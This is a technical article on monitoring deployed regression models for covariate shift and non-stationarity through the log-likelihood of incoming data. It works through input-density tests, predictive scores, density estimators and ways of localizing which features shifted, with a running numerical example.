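# Detecting covariate shift and non-stationarity in deployed regression models from the log-likelihood of incoming data

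## What does it mean to monitor a regression model by its log-likelihood?

Log-likelihood monitoring checks whether a deployed regression model still receives data like its training data. A regression model predicts a number from other numbers, such as a home's price from its floor area and age, or tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather forecast. An analyst keeps a statistical description of the training data and calculates how probable each new observation is under that description. A run of improbable observations suggests that the data have changed, in which case the accuracy measured before release may no longer hold.

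The obvious alternative, monitoring prediction errors, requires true outcomes, which often arrive too late or not at all. A home valued in March may not sell until September, or the owner may decide to stay. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe true outcomes after release as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. They also cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, note that nobody would need a model to identify skin lesions if the true labels were available. The problem is milder in forecasting, since yesterday's electricity demand does become known, though too late to improve yesterday's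 forecast.

### From a predicted number to a predicted distribution

A continuous quantity, such as the floor area of a home, has zero probability of taking any exact value, so statisticians work with probability density, which is probability per unit of the quantity. If the density at 80 square metres is 0.01, about 1% of homes fall in a band one square metre wide around 80. A density can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak.

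The log-likelihood of an observation is the natural logarithm of the density that a model gives to it, measured in nats. (In textbooks, "likelihood" usually means the density as a function of the model's parameters, with the data held fixed. Monitoring uses the same term, although the parameters are fixed and the data vary.) Logarithms are convenient because the densities of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add and can be averaged over a day or a month. Many authors report minus that average, the negative log-likelihood or NLL, for which lower is better.

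A log-likelihood of −3 is informative only when compared with the log-likelihood of other data in the same units under the same model. For example, converting floor areas from square metres to square feet divides every density by 10.76 and so lowers every log-likelihood by 2.38, even though the homes are the same.

Ordinary regression returns a single number, which gives the eventual outcome no density at all. For that, the model has to output a distribution, most simply a normal one with mean μ(x) and variance σ², where x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome. The logarithm of the density that it gives to the outcome is then

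log p(y|x) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²).

The last term is the squared error divided by twice the variance. The term before it penalizes wide distributions. Suppose a model predicts a home price of 300,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, and the home sells for 340,000. The error lowers the log-likelihood by 2 nats. With a standard deviation of 40,000, the same error would lower it by only 0.5 nats, but doubling the standard deviation also lowers the log-likelihood of every sale by 0.69 nats, regardless of the error. If σ² is the same for all inputs, monitoring the log-likelihood amounts to monitoring the squared error on another scale.

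Neural networks can produce such distributions too. Bishop and Qazaz describe the mixture density network, whose outputs set the parameters of a mixture of simple distributions; a single normal distribution is a special case. They also warn that maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable, can systematically underestimate the noise. This happens because the fitted curve partly follows the noise in the training data. When the true relation is a straight line and the noise has constant variance, fitting a line to 20 points by maximum likelihood underestimates that variance by 10% on average.

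The training data are a poor baseline because the model gives them a higher log-likelihood than it would give fresh data, even if nothing had changed. The modeller should instead compare incoming data with reference data, which come from the training distribution but were held out from fitting, such as a random tenth of last year's home sales. Cobb and Van Looveren require the same of any procedure that uses the model to look for a shift.

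### Two log-likelihoods, and when each becomes available

The probability of seeing a particular home sell at a particular price is the probability of that home coming up, times the probability of the price given the home. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x).

The left-hand side is the joint log-likelihood. On the right, log p(x) is the input density, on a logarithmic scale, and log p(y|x) is the predictive score, also known as the log score. (Strictly, the identity holds for one joint model, and a monitor builds that model by multiplying its two parts.)

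The input density p(x) can be computed as soon as the inputs arrive, but the predictive score log p(y|x) can be computed only once the outcome is known. A regression model that outputs a distribution supplies only p(y|x), because fitting it doesn't require a description of how the inputs are distributed. Computing log p(x) therefore requires a second model, of the inputs alone, and the quality of the monitoring then depends on that model.

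Adding the two terms and monitoring their sum works badly when there are many inputs. For 100 independent standard normal inputs, the log density averages about −142 with a standard deviation of about 7 across observations, while the predictive score of a correct normal model has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The ordinary scatter of the inputs could therefore hide a serious deterioration in the predictions. Monitoring the terms separately also shows which of them changed.

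### The kinds of change

The standard terms follow the same split. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome given the input does not. For example, more large homes come on the market, but any given home would sell for the same price as before. In concept shift, the distribution of the outcome given the input changes, as when interest rates rise and the same flat sells for less. Dolin and colleagues reserve "concept drift" for cases where the distribution of the inputs stays the same, whereas Cobb and Van Looveren use "concept shift" whenever the relation between input and outcome has changed. The wider sense is more useful for a regression model, because a rise in interest rates may also alter which homes people sell. If the distribution of the inputs does stay the same, monitoring the inputs alone cannot reveal the change.

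Non-stationarity, the broadest term, covers any change over time in the distribution that generates the data. Electricity demand shows most kinds of change. It shifts abruptly when a factory closes, gradually as heat pumps spread over a decade, and seasonally each winter. Much of the theory assumes the simplest pattern, in which the data follow one distribution until an unknown time and another afterwards.

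The density ratio, w(x), measures how far the inputs have moved at a given point. It is the density of an input in the new data divided by its density in the training data. If homes of about 150 square metres turn up twice as often as they used to, w is 2 there. (It is also known as the importance weight, because the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000 to weight the training data by it when refitting a model.)

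A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true relation. A straight line for electricity demand against temperature is misspecified wherever people heat in winter and cool in summer, because the true curve dips in the middle. The best-fitting line then depends on which temperatures the training data contained. Nearly every model in practical use is misspecified to some degree.

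### Bishop's pipeline

At a conference in Amsterdam in September 1993, Christopher Bishop presented the idea of validating a neural network by the density of its inputs. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) described an obstacle to industrial use, which was that engineers found it hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine service. One important source of error was inputs that differ significantly from the training data, so Bishop proposed measuring how novel each input is.

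Why novelty should bear on reliability follows from how regression models learn. Fitting by squared error means making the following quantity small:

∫ (f(x) − m(x))² p(x) dx + noise,

where f(x) is the model's prediction and m(x) is the true average outcome at x. The input density p(x) multiplies the miss. Where training inputs are plentiful a miss is expensive, and where they are scarce the prediction can be almost anything at hardly any cost. Bishop was also among the authors of a related result about error bars. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, studied generalized linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the inputs. They showed that in dense regions the part of the predictive variance due to uncertainty about the weights can be roughly inversely proportional to the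 input density. Neither argument implies that a prediction at a rare input is wrong. The training data simply did little to pin it down.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution), recount that Bishop treated novelty detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that an input came from the training distribution or that it came from some other distribution. The sensible statistic is the ratio of the other distribution's density to the training density p(x). The other density isn't known in advance, so Bishop assumed it was constant over a wide region. The ratio then depends only on p(x), and calling an input novel when the ratio is high is the same as calling it novel when log p(x) falls below a threshold.

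For example, suppose familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution with density p(x), novel inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10 with density 0.05, and one input in a hundred is novel. An input is more likely novel than familiar when 0.01 × 0.05 exceeds 0.99 × p(x), which means log p(x) is below about −7.6. This happens when the input is more than 3.65 from zero, as roughly one familiar input in 4,000 is. The threshold depends on the constant density assumed for novel inputs, which is a guess about data that nobody has seen. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) later disputed the accompanying assumption that familiar inputs lie where the density is high.

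Bishop demonstrated the procedure on oil flow. Offshore platforms sent oil, water and gas ashore through a single pipe to save the expense of separating them at sea. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that the operators then needed to know how much of the flow was oil, both to manage the reservoir and to settle accounts when the oil changed hands. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes the measurement, in which gamma rays of two energies cross the pipe along several lines and a neural network helps to recover the fractions from the readings. The three fluids can arrange themselves in many ways inside the pipe, and a network that had not been trained on a particular arrangement would still return an oil fraction. The surest way to check that figure was to separate the fluids, which was the expense the operators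 wanted to avoid, so a test that needs only the inputs suits this problem well.

According to *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019), Bishop estimated the density with radial basis functions, by adding up smooth bumps placed around the input space. The same paper notes that such estimates typically do not scale to the many dimensions of modern data. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives a hundred cells for two inputs and ten billion for ten, which is more than any training set can fill. Later work replaced the bumps with neural networks that learn a density, but kept the one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood, which *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, still includes the threshold among the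 methods it tests.

The predictive score developed separately, though partly through Bishop's work, since he also introduced mixture density networks in 1994. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, lists the input distribution, the uncertainty in the network's parameters and the noise on the target as distinct effects that anyone judging a prediction's reliability has to understand.

### A running example

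A case small enough to work out by hand will be useful from here on. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and the outcome is

y = x + 0.3x² + noise, with noise of variance 0.25.

Here x could be floor area, in standard deviations from the average, and y could be price on a similar scale. Large homes fetch more than a straight line would suggest. The curve also turns up for very small homes, which is unrealistic. The modeller fits a straight line with normal noise of constant variance, so the model is deliberately misspecified.

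With unlimited training data, the slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The linear part of y contributes 1 to the covariance. The quadratic part contributes 0.3 times the average of x³, which is zero by symmetry, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the average outcome at the average input, and the average outcome is 0.3 because x² averages 1. The best line is therefore 0.3 + x.

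Subtracting the line from the outcome leaves 0.3(x² − 1) plus the noise. Under N(0,1) the variance of x² is 2, so the curvature that the line misses contributes 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 to the residual variance. The noise adds 0.25, for a total of 0.43. The fitted model therefore predicts N(0.3 + x, 0.43), where the variance includes both the missed curvature and the real noise.

On reference data, the log input density averages −1.419 nats and the predictive score averages −0.997, so the joint log-likelihood averages −2.416. A model with the true curve and the true noise would have an average predictive score of −0.726. The straight-line model therefore scores 0.271 nats lower per observation before any shift occurs, and a monitor that takes its baseline from this model's own reference data includes that loss in the baseline.

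The averages hide a good deal of variation between inputs:

| Input x | True average outcome | Line's prediction | log p(x) | Average log p(y\|x) at this x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.919 | −0.892 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.419 | −0.788 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.919 | −1.730 |

The predictive score is higher at 1 and −1, where the line crosses the true curve, than at 0, the most common input. At 2, both the predictive score and the input density are low. Fewer than one in twenty training inputs lie that far from zero, so the error of 0.9 there had little effect on the fitted line.

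## Why do shifted inputs usually receive a lower density?

Maximum likelihood fitting raises the density where the training inputs lie. Because a density must integrate to one, it has to be lower elsewhere, and inputs that shift away from the training data usually fall where it is lower. An exact identity describes when this happens.

Suppose the new inputs come from a distribution with density q. At any point x, log p(x) equals log q(x) minus log(q(x)/p(x)). Averaging over the new inputs gives

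E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the new inputs, the average of −log q(x) over them. It measures how spread out they are, and doubling the spread of one input variable adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the new inputs. It is the average log-likelihood lost per input when the new inputs are scored with the old density p instead of their own density q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

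If p is exactly the density of the training inputs, the divergence before the shift is zero and the mean is −H(p). After the shift, the mean is lower if and only if the divergence exceeds the loss of entropy, H(p) − H(q). A shift that does not reduce the entropy must therefore lower the mean. Many ordinary shifts are of this kind. For example, a miscalibrated instrument that adds a constant to every reading moves the distribution without narrowing it, and a lender that expands into new regions usually gets more varied applicants.

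The exceptions are shifts that make the inputs less varied. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used the identity to explain why image models sometimes give unfamiliar pictures a higher density than familiar ones, and noted that a perfect model of the training data would not prevent it. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) varied the entropy directly by training Glow, a neural density model, on real images and scoring images of pure random noise with different variances. The AUROC of the log-likelihood rose towards 1 as the variance of the noise increased.

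### The running example after three shifts

In the running example p is N(0,1). If the new inputs follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the average log-density is

E_q[log p(x)] = −0.919 − ½(m² + s²).

| New inputs | Entropy H(q) | Divergence KL(q‖p) | Mean log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), no shift | 1.419 | 0 | −1.419 |
| N(2, 1) | 1.419 | 2.000 | −3.419 |
| N(0, 0.25) | 0.726 | 0.318 | −1.044 |
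| N(0.8, 0.36) | 0.908 | 0.511 | −1.419 |

If x is floor area, the shift to N(2,1) makes every home two standard deviations larger, and the mean log-likelihood drops by 2 nats. In the shift to N(0, 0.25), very small and very large homes disappear from the market, and the mean log-likelihood rises. A broken data feed that filled in the training average for every home would raise it further, to −0.919, the highest possible value.

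In the last row, the average home is 0.8 standard deviations larger and the spread is 40% narrower. This is a bigger divergence than in the row above, but the mean log-density is the same as before the shift. The formula depends only on m² + s², so any normal shift for which that sum is 1 leaves the mean unchanged.

The obvious test raises an alarm when a batch's average log-likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of 50 unshifted homes, that average has a standard error of 0.1. The shift to N(2,1) lowers it by about 20 standard errors, the contraction raises it by about 3.75, and the last shift leaves it unchanged on average. A one-sided test therefore detects the first shift but misses the other two.

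Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a two-sided test, which raises an alarm when

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H(p) | > ε

for a batch of M inputs. The first term inside the bars is the batch's NLL and the second is its expected value if nothing has changed. This catches the contraction. The test is useful mainly for batches, since one home of average size is unremarkable but fifty in a row are suspicious. That may be why it did worse in a comparison by Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, who worked with 47 tables containing labelled anomalies. The task there was to pick out individual odd rows, and plain one-sided likelihood beat the two-sided test on every aggregate measure. Its AUROC averaged 0.86 and fell below 0.5 on only one table. For single rows of tabular data, then, "unusual" does nearly always mean "low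 density". (Pictures, with thousands of pixels, are a different matter, which a later section takes up.)

The two-sided test still misses N(0.8, 0.36). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warned of such cases, in which changes in entropy and divergence offset each other. Comparing the whole distribution of log-densities would help here, because their standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.54, but it would miss other shifts. If below-average homes stopped selling and above-average ones sold twice as often, the log-densities would have exactly the same distribution as before, because p is symmetric, even though the divergence would be 0.69 nats. It therefore makes sense to track the average of each input as well as the density. With 50 homes, the average of x after the shift to N(0.8, 0.36) is 5.7 standard errors from zero, so this simple check would detect the shift.

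### Estimating the input density

Several kinds of model can supply p(x). Below, n is the number of training rows and d the number of inputs.

The simplest choice is a single Gaussian with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ:

log p(x) = −½ [ d log 2π + log det Σ + (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ].

The last term in the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the mean after allowing for the spread of each input and the correlations between them. The other terms are constant, so thresholding the log-density is the same as thresholding this distance. Suppose floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9. A home 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 2.4. A home 1.5 standard deviations above average in area and 1.5 below average in rooms has a squared distance of 45, although neither value is unusual on its own.

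A kernel density estimate makes no assumption about the overall shape. Like Bishop's estimate it adds up smooth bumps, here one of width h on every training input:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, h²I).

The analyst has to choose h on held-out data, because the likelihood of the training data grows without limit as h shrinks and the density estimate narrows to a spike at each training input. For smooth densities and the best choice of h, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)). Cutting it tenfold therefore takes about 18 times as much data with one input variable and about 3,200 times as much with ten.

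Gaussian mixtures lie between these two. The density is a weighted sum of K Gaussians,

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ),

and the usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates two steps. It first computes, for each training row, the share of the density that each Gaussian contributes there. It then resets each Gaussian's weight, mean and covariance to averages over the rows, weighted by those shares. No round lowers the training likelihood. A Gaussian can collapse onto a single row, where its density becomes infinite, so software normally puts a floor under the variances.

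#### Neural density models

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that turns the inputs into standard normal noise z = f(x). The change-of-variables formula then gives the density exactly:

log p(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant corrects for stretching. If floor areas follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 25 square metres, f subtracts 100 and divides by 25. An area of 150 becomes z = 2, with log-density −2.919, and adding the correction of −log 25 gives −6.138. Real flows chain many steps that are easy to invert. In a common design, half the inputs pass through unchanged and a neural network computes from them how far to shift the other half. Subtracting the same shift undoes the step, and the step's determinant is 1. Kim and colleagues used this design for their 47 tables, and it beat RealNVP, a flow that also rescales, on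 all their aggregate measures. They chose every method's settings by its average AUROC on the same tables, so all the figures are somewhat higher than a monitor would achieve, since it has no labelled shifts to tune on.

Inputs that take few distinct values, such as the number of bedrooms, cause problems for flows. A flow fits a continuous density, so it can raise the likelihood without limit by putting an ever narrower spike on each value, even though the model describes the data no better. The usual remedy is to add a little random noise to such inputs.

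A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each input as the product of a few hidden variables z, drawn from a standard normal distribution and passed through a neural network called the decoder. The density of x is an integral over all possible z, which nobody can compute exactly. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution r(z|x) over plausible values, and this gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_r[log p(x|z)] − KL(r(z|x)‖p(z)).

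The gap between the log-density and its lower bound is the divergence of the encoder's proposal from the correct distribution of z given x. This gap may widen on unfamiliar inputs because the encoder was trained only on familiar ones. A fall in the bound can still be a useful warning, but it may reflect a lower density, a poorer approximation, or both. Averaging over many draws of z tightens the bound, but each draw requires a decoder pass.

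Some VAE-based detectors don't use the likelihood bound. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, monitored a simulated emergency braking system that estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. Their score is the squared error of a VAE's reconstruction of the image, with more weight on the pixels that most influenced the distance estimate. This weighting makes sense for a regression model because an input density gives irrelevant pixels as much weight as relevant ones.

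#### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit builds a joint density p(x) from one-variable distributions. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan, 2026) gives the recursion: an input node returns the density of one variable, a product node multiplies the values of nodes that cover different variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of the values of nodes that cover the same variables. The top node returns p(x).

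A small circuit for homes might take a weighted average of two clusters. The first has weight 0.7, floor areas from N(70, 20²) and a garden in 10% of cases, and the second has weight 0.3, floor areas from N(140, 40²) and a garden in 80%. For a home of 140 square metres with a garden, the first cluster contributes 0.000003 to the density and the second 0.0024, so log p(x) is about −6.03. If the garden value is missing, the garden nodes are set to 1 and the circuit returns −5.80, the exact log-density of the floor area alone.

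This ability to handle missing values is useful because incomplete rows are common. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), autoencoders built from circuits reconstructed incomplete rows better than all the alternatives on 18 of 20 tables of binary data. Circuits also need little computation. Scassola, Ponsford and colleagues (2026), in *A Sobering Look at Tabular Data Generation via Probabilistic Circuits*, found that circuits matched or beat the leading generators of synthetic tables with a fraction of the computation. d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, compared models that both classify and generate rows on 29 datasets, and a circuit performed best when computation was most limited. Both comparisons evaluated generated rows, not shift detection, so they are indirect evidence for monitoring.

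At larger budgets the best model in that comparison was TabICL, a tabular foundation model. It is a network pre-trained on synthetic tables to predict any column of a new table from the others, using the training rows as context. Multiplying its predictions column by column gives a joint density without any fitting, so log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁). The computation happens during scoring instead, which takes a pass over the context for every column.

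| Model | Fitting | Scoring one input | Categories | Missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | about nd² + d³ operations | about d² | a separate Gaussian for each category | exact: delete their rows and columns from μ and Σ |
| Kernel estimate | only the choice of h | about nd | a special kernel that favours equal categories | exact: leave out their factors |
| Gaussian mixture | about nKd² per round, plus Kd³ | about Kd² | a table of frequencies in each component | exact, component by component |
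| Normalizing flow | many passes over the data | one network pass | added noise | the analyst has to fill them in |
| VAE | many passes over the data | one or more passes through both networks | category probabilities from the decoder | approximate |
| Probabilistic circuit | several passes over the data | one pass, proportional to circuit size | native | exact: set their nodes to 1 |

For a regression model with a few dozen inputs of mixed types and some missing values, a mixture model or a probabilistic circuit seems the natural first choice. A normalizing flow is attractive when the inputs are mostly numerical and complete.

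Missing values can change the log-density even when they are handled exactly. In the homes example, the log-density rose by 0.23 when the garden entry was missing because there was one factor fewer. If agents stop filling in that field, the average log-density changes even though the homes are the same. A fair comparison uses reference rows with the same fields deleted.

### Why the reference values have to come from held-out data

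A baseline from the training data can be misleading, as a rough calculation shows. A Gaussian for 20 inputs has 230 free parameters (20 means and 210 variances and covariances), and a neural network can have thousands of times as many. When a model's form is right, its average log-likelihood on the training rows exceeds that on fresh rows by about the number of parameters divided by the number of training rows. (Akaike's information criterion, used to choose between models, rests on the same approximation.) With 1,000 training rows, the Gaussian's excess is 0.23 nats. The average over a new batch of 1,000 rows has a standard error of about 0.1, so comparing it with the training average would show a drop of more than two standard errors even if nothing had changed.

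Tests can raise far too many false alarms on large batches when their reference values come from samples of the fitted model instead of data set aside for the purpose. Bhumika and colleagues set their tests to a false-alarm rate of 5%, took reference values from samples of the trained circuit, and tested real held-out batches from five tabular datasets. The likelihood test flagged about 5% of batches of 10 rows and 45% of batches of 1,000. A two-sided test of the kind described above flagged 75% of the larger batches. When the batches also came from the circuit, both rates stayed at about 5%.

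The identity gives an average log-density of −H(p) on the model's own samples and −H(p₀) − KL(p₀‖p) on genuine inputs with density p₀. These averages generally differ because no fitted model is perfect. The difference stays fixed while the standard error shrinks as the batch grows, so a large enough batch will almost always reveal it. Using held-out data as the reference avoids this problem because the same misfit affects both averages and cancels.

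Nalisnick and colleagues set their threshold ε by drawing many batches of size M, with replacement, from a held-out set, computing the test statistic for each, and taking a high quantile of the results. Using the training average in place of H(p) biases the statistic, but the threshold accounts for this because the held-out batches go through the same formula. For single inputs, Cai and colleagues split the data into training and calibration sets. The p-value of a new input is the fraction of calibration inputs with scores at least as unusual as its own. If 10 of 500 calibration inputs meet this condition, the p-value is 0.02.

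### Tracing a drop to particular inputs

An alarm on log p(x) doesn't show which input caused it. Checking each input's own distribution is the natural first step, but it misses shifts that change only the relation between inputs. In the earlier example, floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9. If a faulty database join attaches each home's room count to some other home, each column keeps the same distribution, but the average joint log-density falls by 4.3 nats.

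Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, tackled this for networks of sensors, where an attacker might replay yesterday's readings from one device. The replayed readings look normal alone but no longer agree with the neighbouring sensors. Their method therefore tests, for each feature j, whether its distribution given all the other features has changed. Running a separate test for every feature is slow, and they found a shortcut in the identity

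∂/∂xⱼ log p(xⱼ | all other features) = ∂/∂xⱼ log p(x).

The two log-densities differ only by a term that doesn't contain xⱼ, so their derivatives with respect to xⱼ are equal. A single gradient of the joint log-density therefore covers all the features. The method fits one density to the reference data and another to the new data, then measures how much the gradients of their logs differ for each feature.

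In simulations with 25 sensors, one of which might be compromised, a Gaussian version of this test identified the compromised sensor with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96 when the sensors were moderately dependent. Tests on each sensor alone had a recall of zero. The gradient version took 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a Gaussian model with a conventional test statistic and 2.2 seconds for a method based on nearest neighbours. When the sensors were almost independent, its recall inevitably fell, to 0.13, because there was little dependence between sensors for a compromised one to disrupt.

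Attacks were harder to detect in real data. When Kulinski and colleagues kept data on household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in time order, the basic test flagged every batch, including those they hadn't tampered with, because the data drifted naturally. When they calibrated the threshold on contiguous stretches of clean data, the test detected only 9%, 2% and 0% of attacks, respectively. After they shuffled the rows to remove the time pattern, the same procedure detected at least 83%.

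Conditional tests also have trouble identifying which input is corrupt. In the faulty join, the distribution of rooms given area has changed, but so has that of area given rooms. With only two inputs and no reason to trust one more than the other, the data alone cannot determine which column is corrupt. With many inputs, the corrupt one is usually inconsistent with several others, while each of those is inconsistent only with it, so the largest statistic tends to belong to the corrupt input.

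Later methods dropped the density model. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) introduced DataFix, which trains a random forest to tell reference rows from new ones. If the forest succeeds, DataFix deletes the features it relied on most and trains another, repeating until the two sets are nearly indistinguishable or half the features are gone. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on more than a thousand tables with simulated shifts, so that it can identify the shifted features in an unseen table without further training. The network roughly matched DataFix in accuracy and was about 36 times faster on average. It also clearly beat the conditional tests, even though those were told how many features had shifted. A team that monitors log p(x) can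 reasonably keep using it to detect a shift and use one of these tools to find which features shifted.

Circuits can hint at where the shift is with less computation, because each node has its own likelihood. Bhumika and colleagues rank the nodes by how far each one's average on the new batch is from its expected value, then look at which variables the top nodes cover. They describe the results as cues to the shift's location, not as its causes. Their version works only with discrete inputs.

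Another approach divides the drop in average log-density among the inputs. This is possible because log p(x) is a sum of conditional terms, but the split depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose homes become two standard deviations larger and the relation between area and rooms stays the same, so they also have more rooms. The average joint log-density falls by 2 nats. Taking area first and rooms given area second assigns all 2 nats to area. The reverse order assigns 1.62 nats to rooms and 0.38 to area, which would lead someone to investigate the room count even though its relation to area hasn't changed.

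Knowing what causes what can settle the order. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes a change in one of the relations between variables from a change that starts in an input with no causes in the system and spreads through stable relations. The room counts are an example of the second kind. Sometimes the analyst instead wants to know how much each change contributed to a shift in one variable, such as the average price. The method in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) calculates this by replacing old conditional distributions with new ones. The result again depends on the order of the replacements, even with the causal graph fixed, so the method averages over all orders, which gives Shapley values. The analyst has to supply the causal graph, which the method assumes is correct.

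## What happens to the predictive score when only the inputs have moved?

When only the inputs have moved, the predictive score changes if the model's errors, or the noise in the outcome, are larger or smaller at the new inputs than at the old ones. A correct model with constant noise therefore keeps its score, however unfamiliar the inputs are. If the model is misspecified, its score can get much worse or even improve.

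When the stated variance may depend on the input, the normal log score from the first section becomes

log p(y|x) = −½ log(2πσ²(x)) − (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The first term depends only on the stated uncertainty, so an analyst can compute it before the outcome arrives. The second term is the squared error relative to that uncertainty. Write m(x) for the true average outcome at x and v(x) for the true noise variance. The expected squared error at x is then v(x) + (m(x) − μ(x))², and averaging over new inputs with density q gives

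E_q[log p(y|x)] = −½ E_q[log 2πσ²(x)] − ½ E_q[(v(x) + (m(x) − μ(x))²) / σ²(x)].

Under covariate shift, m and v stay the same functions, and only q changes. If the model is correct, so that μ = m and σ² = v, the second term is −½ for every q. If the noise is also constant, the first term does not change either, so the expected score stays the same.

When the noise variance depends on the inputs, a shift in the inputs can change even a correct model's score. Suppose the prices of large homes have twice the noise variance of the others. If the market shifts entirely from the other homes to large ones, the score drops by ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats, although the model is still correct. The second term would still average −½, so recording the two terms separately helps. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World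 Data*, proposed a similar check, the root mean squared error (RMSE) divided by the square root of the average stated variance. This ratio should be close to 1. On weather data, it was much closer to 1 for an ensemble of ten models than for a single model.

### The straight line and the correct curve

The running example has constant noise and a straight-line model that misses the curvature. At any x the line differs from the true average by 0.3(x² − 1), so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 E_q[(x² − 1)²]. The table gives the result for the four input distributions from the previous section. The coverage column shows how often the outcome falls inside the line's 90% prediction interval.

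| Inputs | Line's mean squared error | Line's score | Coverage of the line's 90% interval | Correct quadratic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), no shift | 0.430 | −0.997 | 91% | −0.726 |
| N(2, 1) | 3.310 | −4.346 | 53% | −0.726 |
| N(0, 0.25) | 0.312 | −0.860 | 95% | −0.726 |
| N(0.8, 0.36) | 0.356 | −0.911 | 93% | −0.726 |

The line's predictive variance is 0.43 for every input, so the first term of its score is −0.497 in every row and only the errors make the scores differ. When every home becomes two standard deviations larger, the mean squared error rises almost eightfold and the score drops by 3.35 nats. A concept shift could produce a drop of the same size, so the drop alone doesn't identify the cause. When the extreme homes disappear, the score improves because the line predicted those homes worst. The shift in the last row, which left the average input density unchanged,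 makes the predictions slightly better here.

The quadratic model's constant score assumes unlimited training data. With n training rows, errors in the three fitted coefficients worsen the score by roughly E_q[1 + x² + (x² − 1)²/2] / (2n) nats. For 100 rows, that is about 0.015 nats on the training inputs and 0.115 on N(2,1). The model has the right form in both cases, but small errors in the coefficients produce larger prediction errors for homes far from the average.

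### Models that widen their predictions

A model's score can fall less if it predicts a larger variance where larger errors are likely. For a mean squared error S, the best constant variance to predict is S, which gives a score of −½ log(2πS) − ½. If the line had predicted a variance of 3.31 on N(2,1), its score would have been −2.017, a fall of 1.02 nats rather than the 3.35 nats it loses when the predicted variance stays at 0.43. The score falls with the logarithm of the error's size when the predicted variance grows to match the error, but with the square of the error when the variance stays fixed.

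Gaussian processes widen in this way automatically. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values of the function at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) sets their covariance, which usually shrinks as the two inputs move apart. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the training inputs, k* the vector of covariances between the training inputs and a new input x*, and v the noise variance. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction is normal with

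mean = k*ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y,

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k* + v.

The subtracted term is the uncertainty that the training data remove. Far from all the training inputs, k* approaches zero, so nothing is removed and the prediction returns to the prior. For example, suppose a model has a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25, the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), and a single training home with x = 0 and outcome 2. Its prediction is N(1.60, 0.45) at x = 0, N(0.97, 0.96) at x = 1, and N(0.02, 1.25) at x = 3, where the training home has almost no influence.

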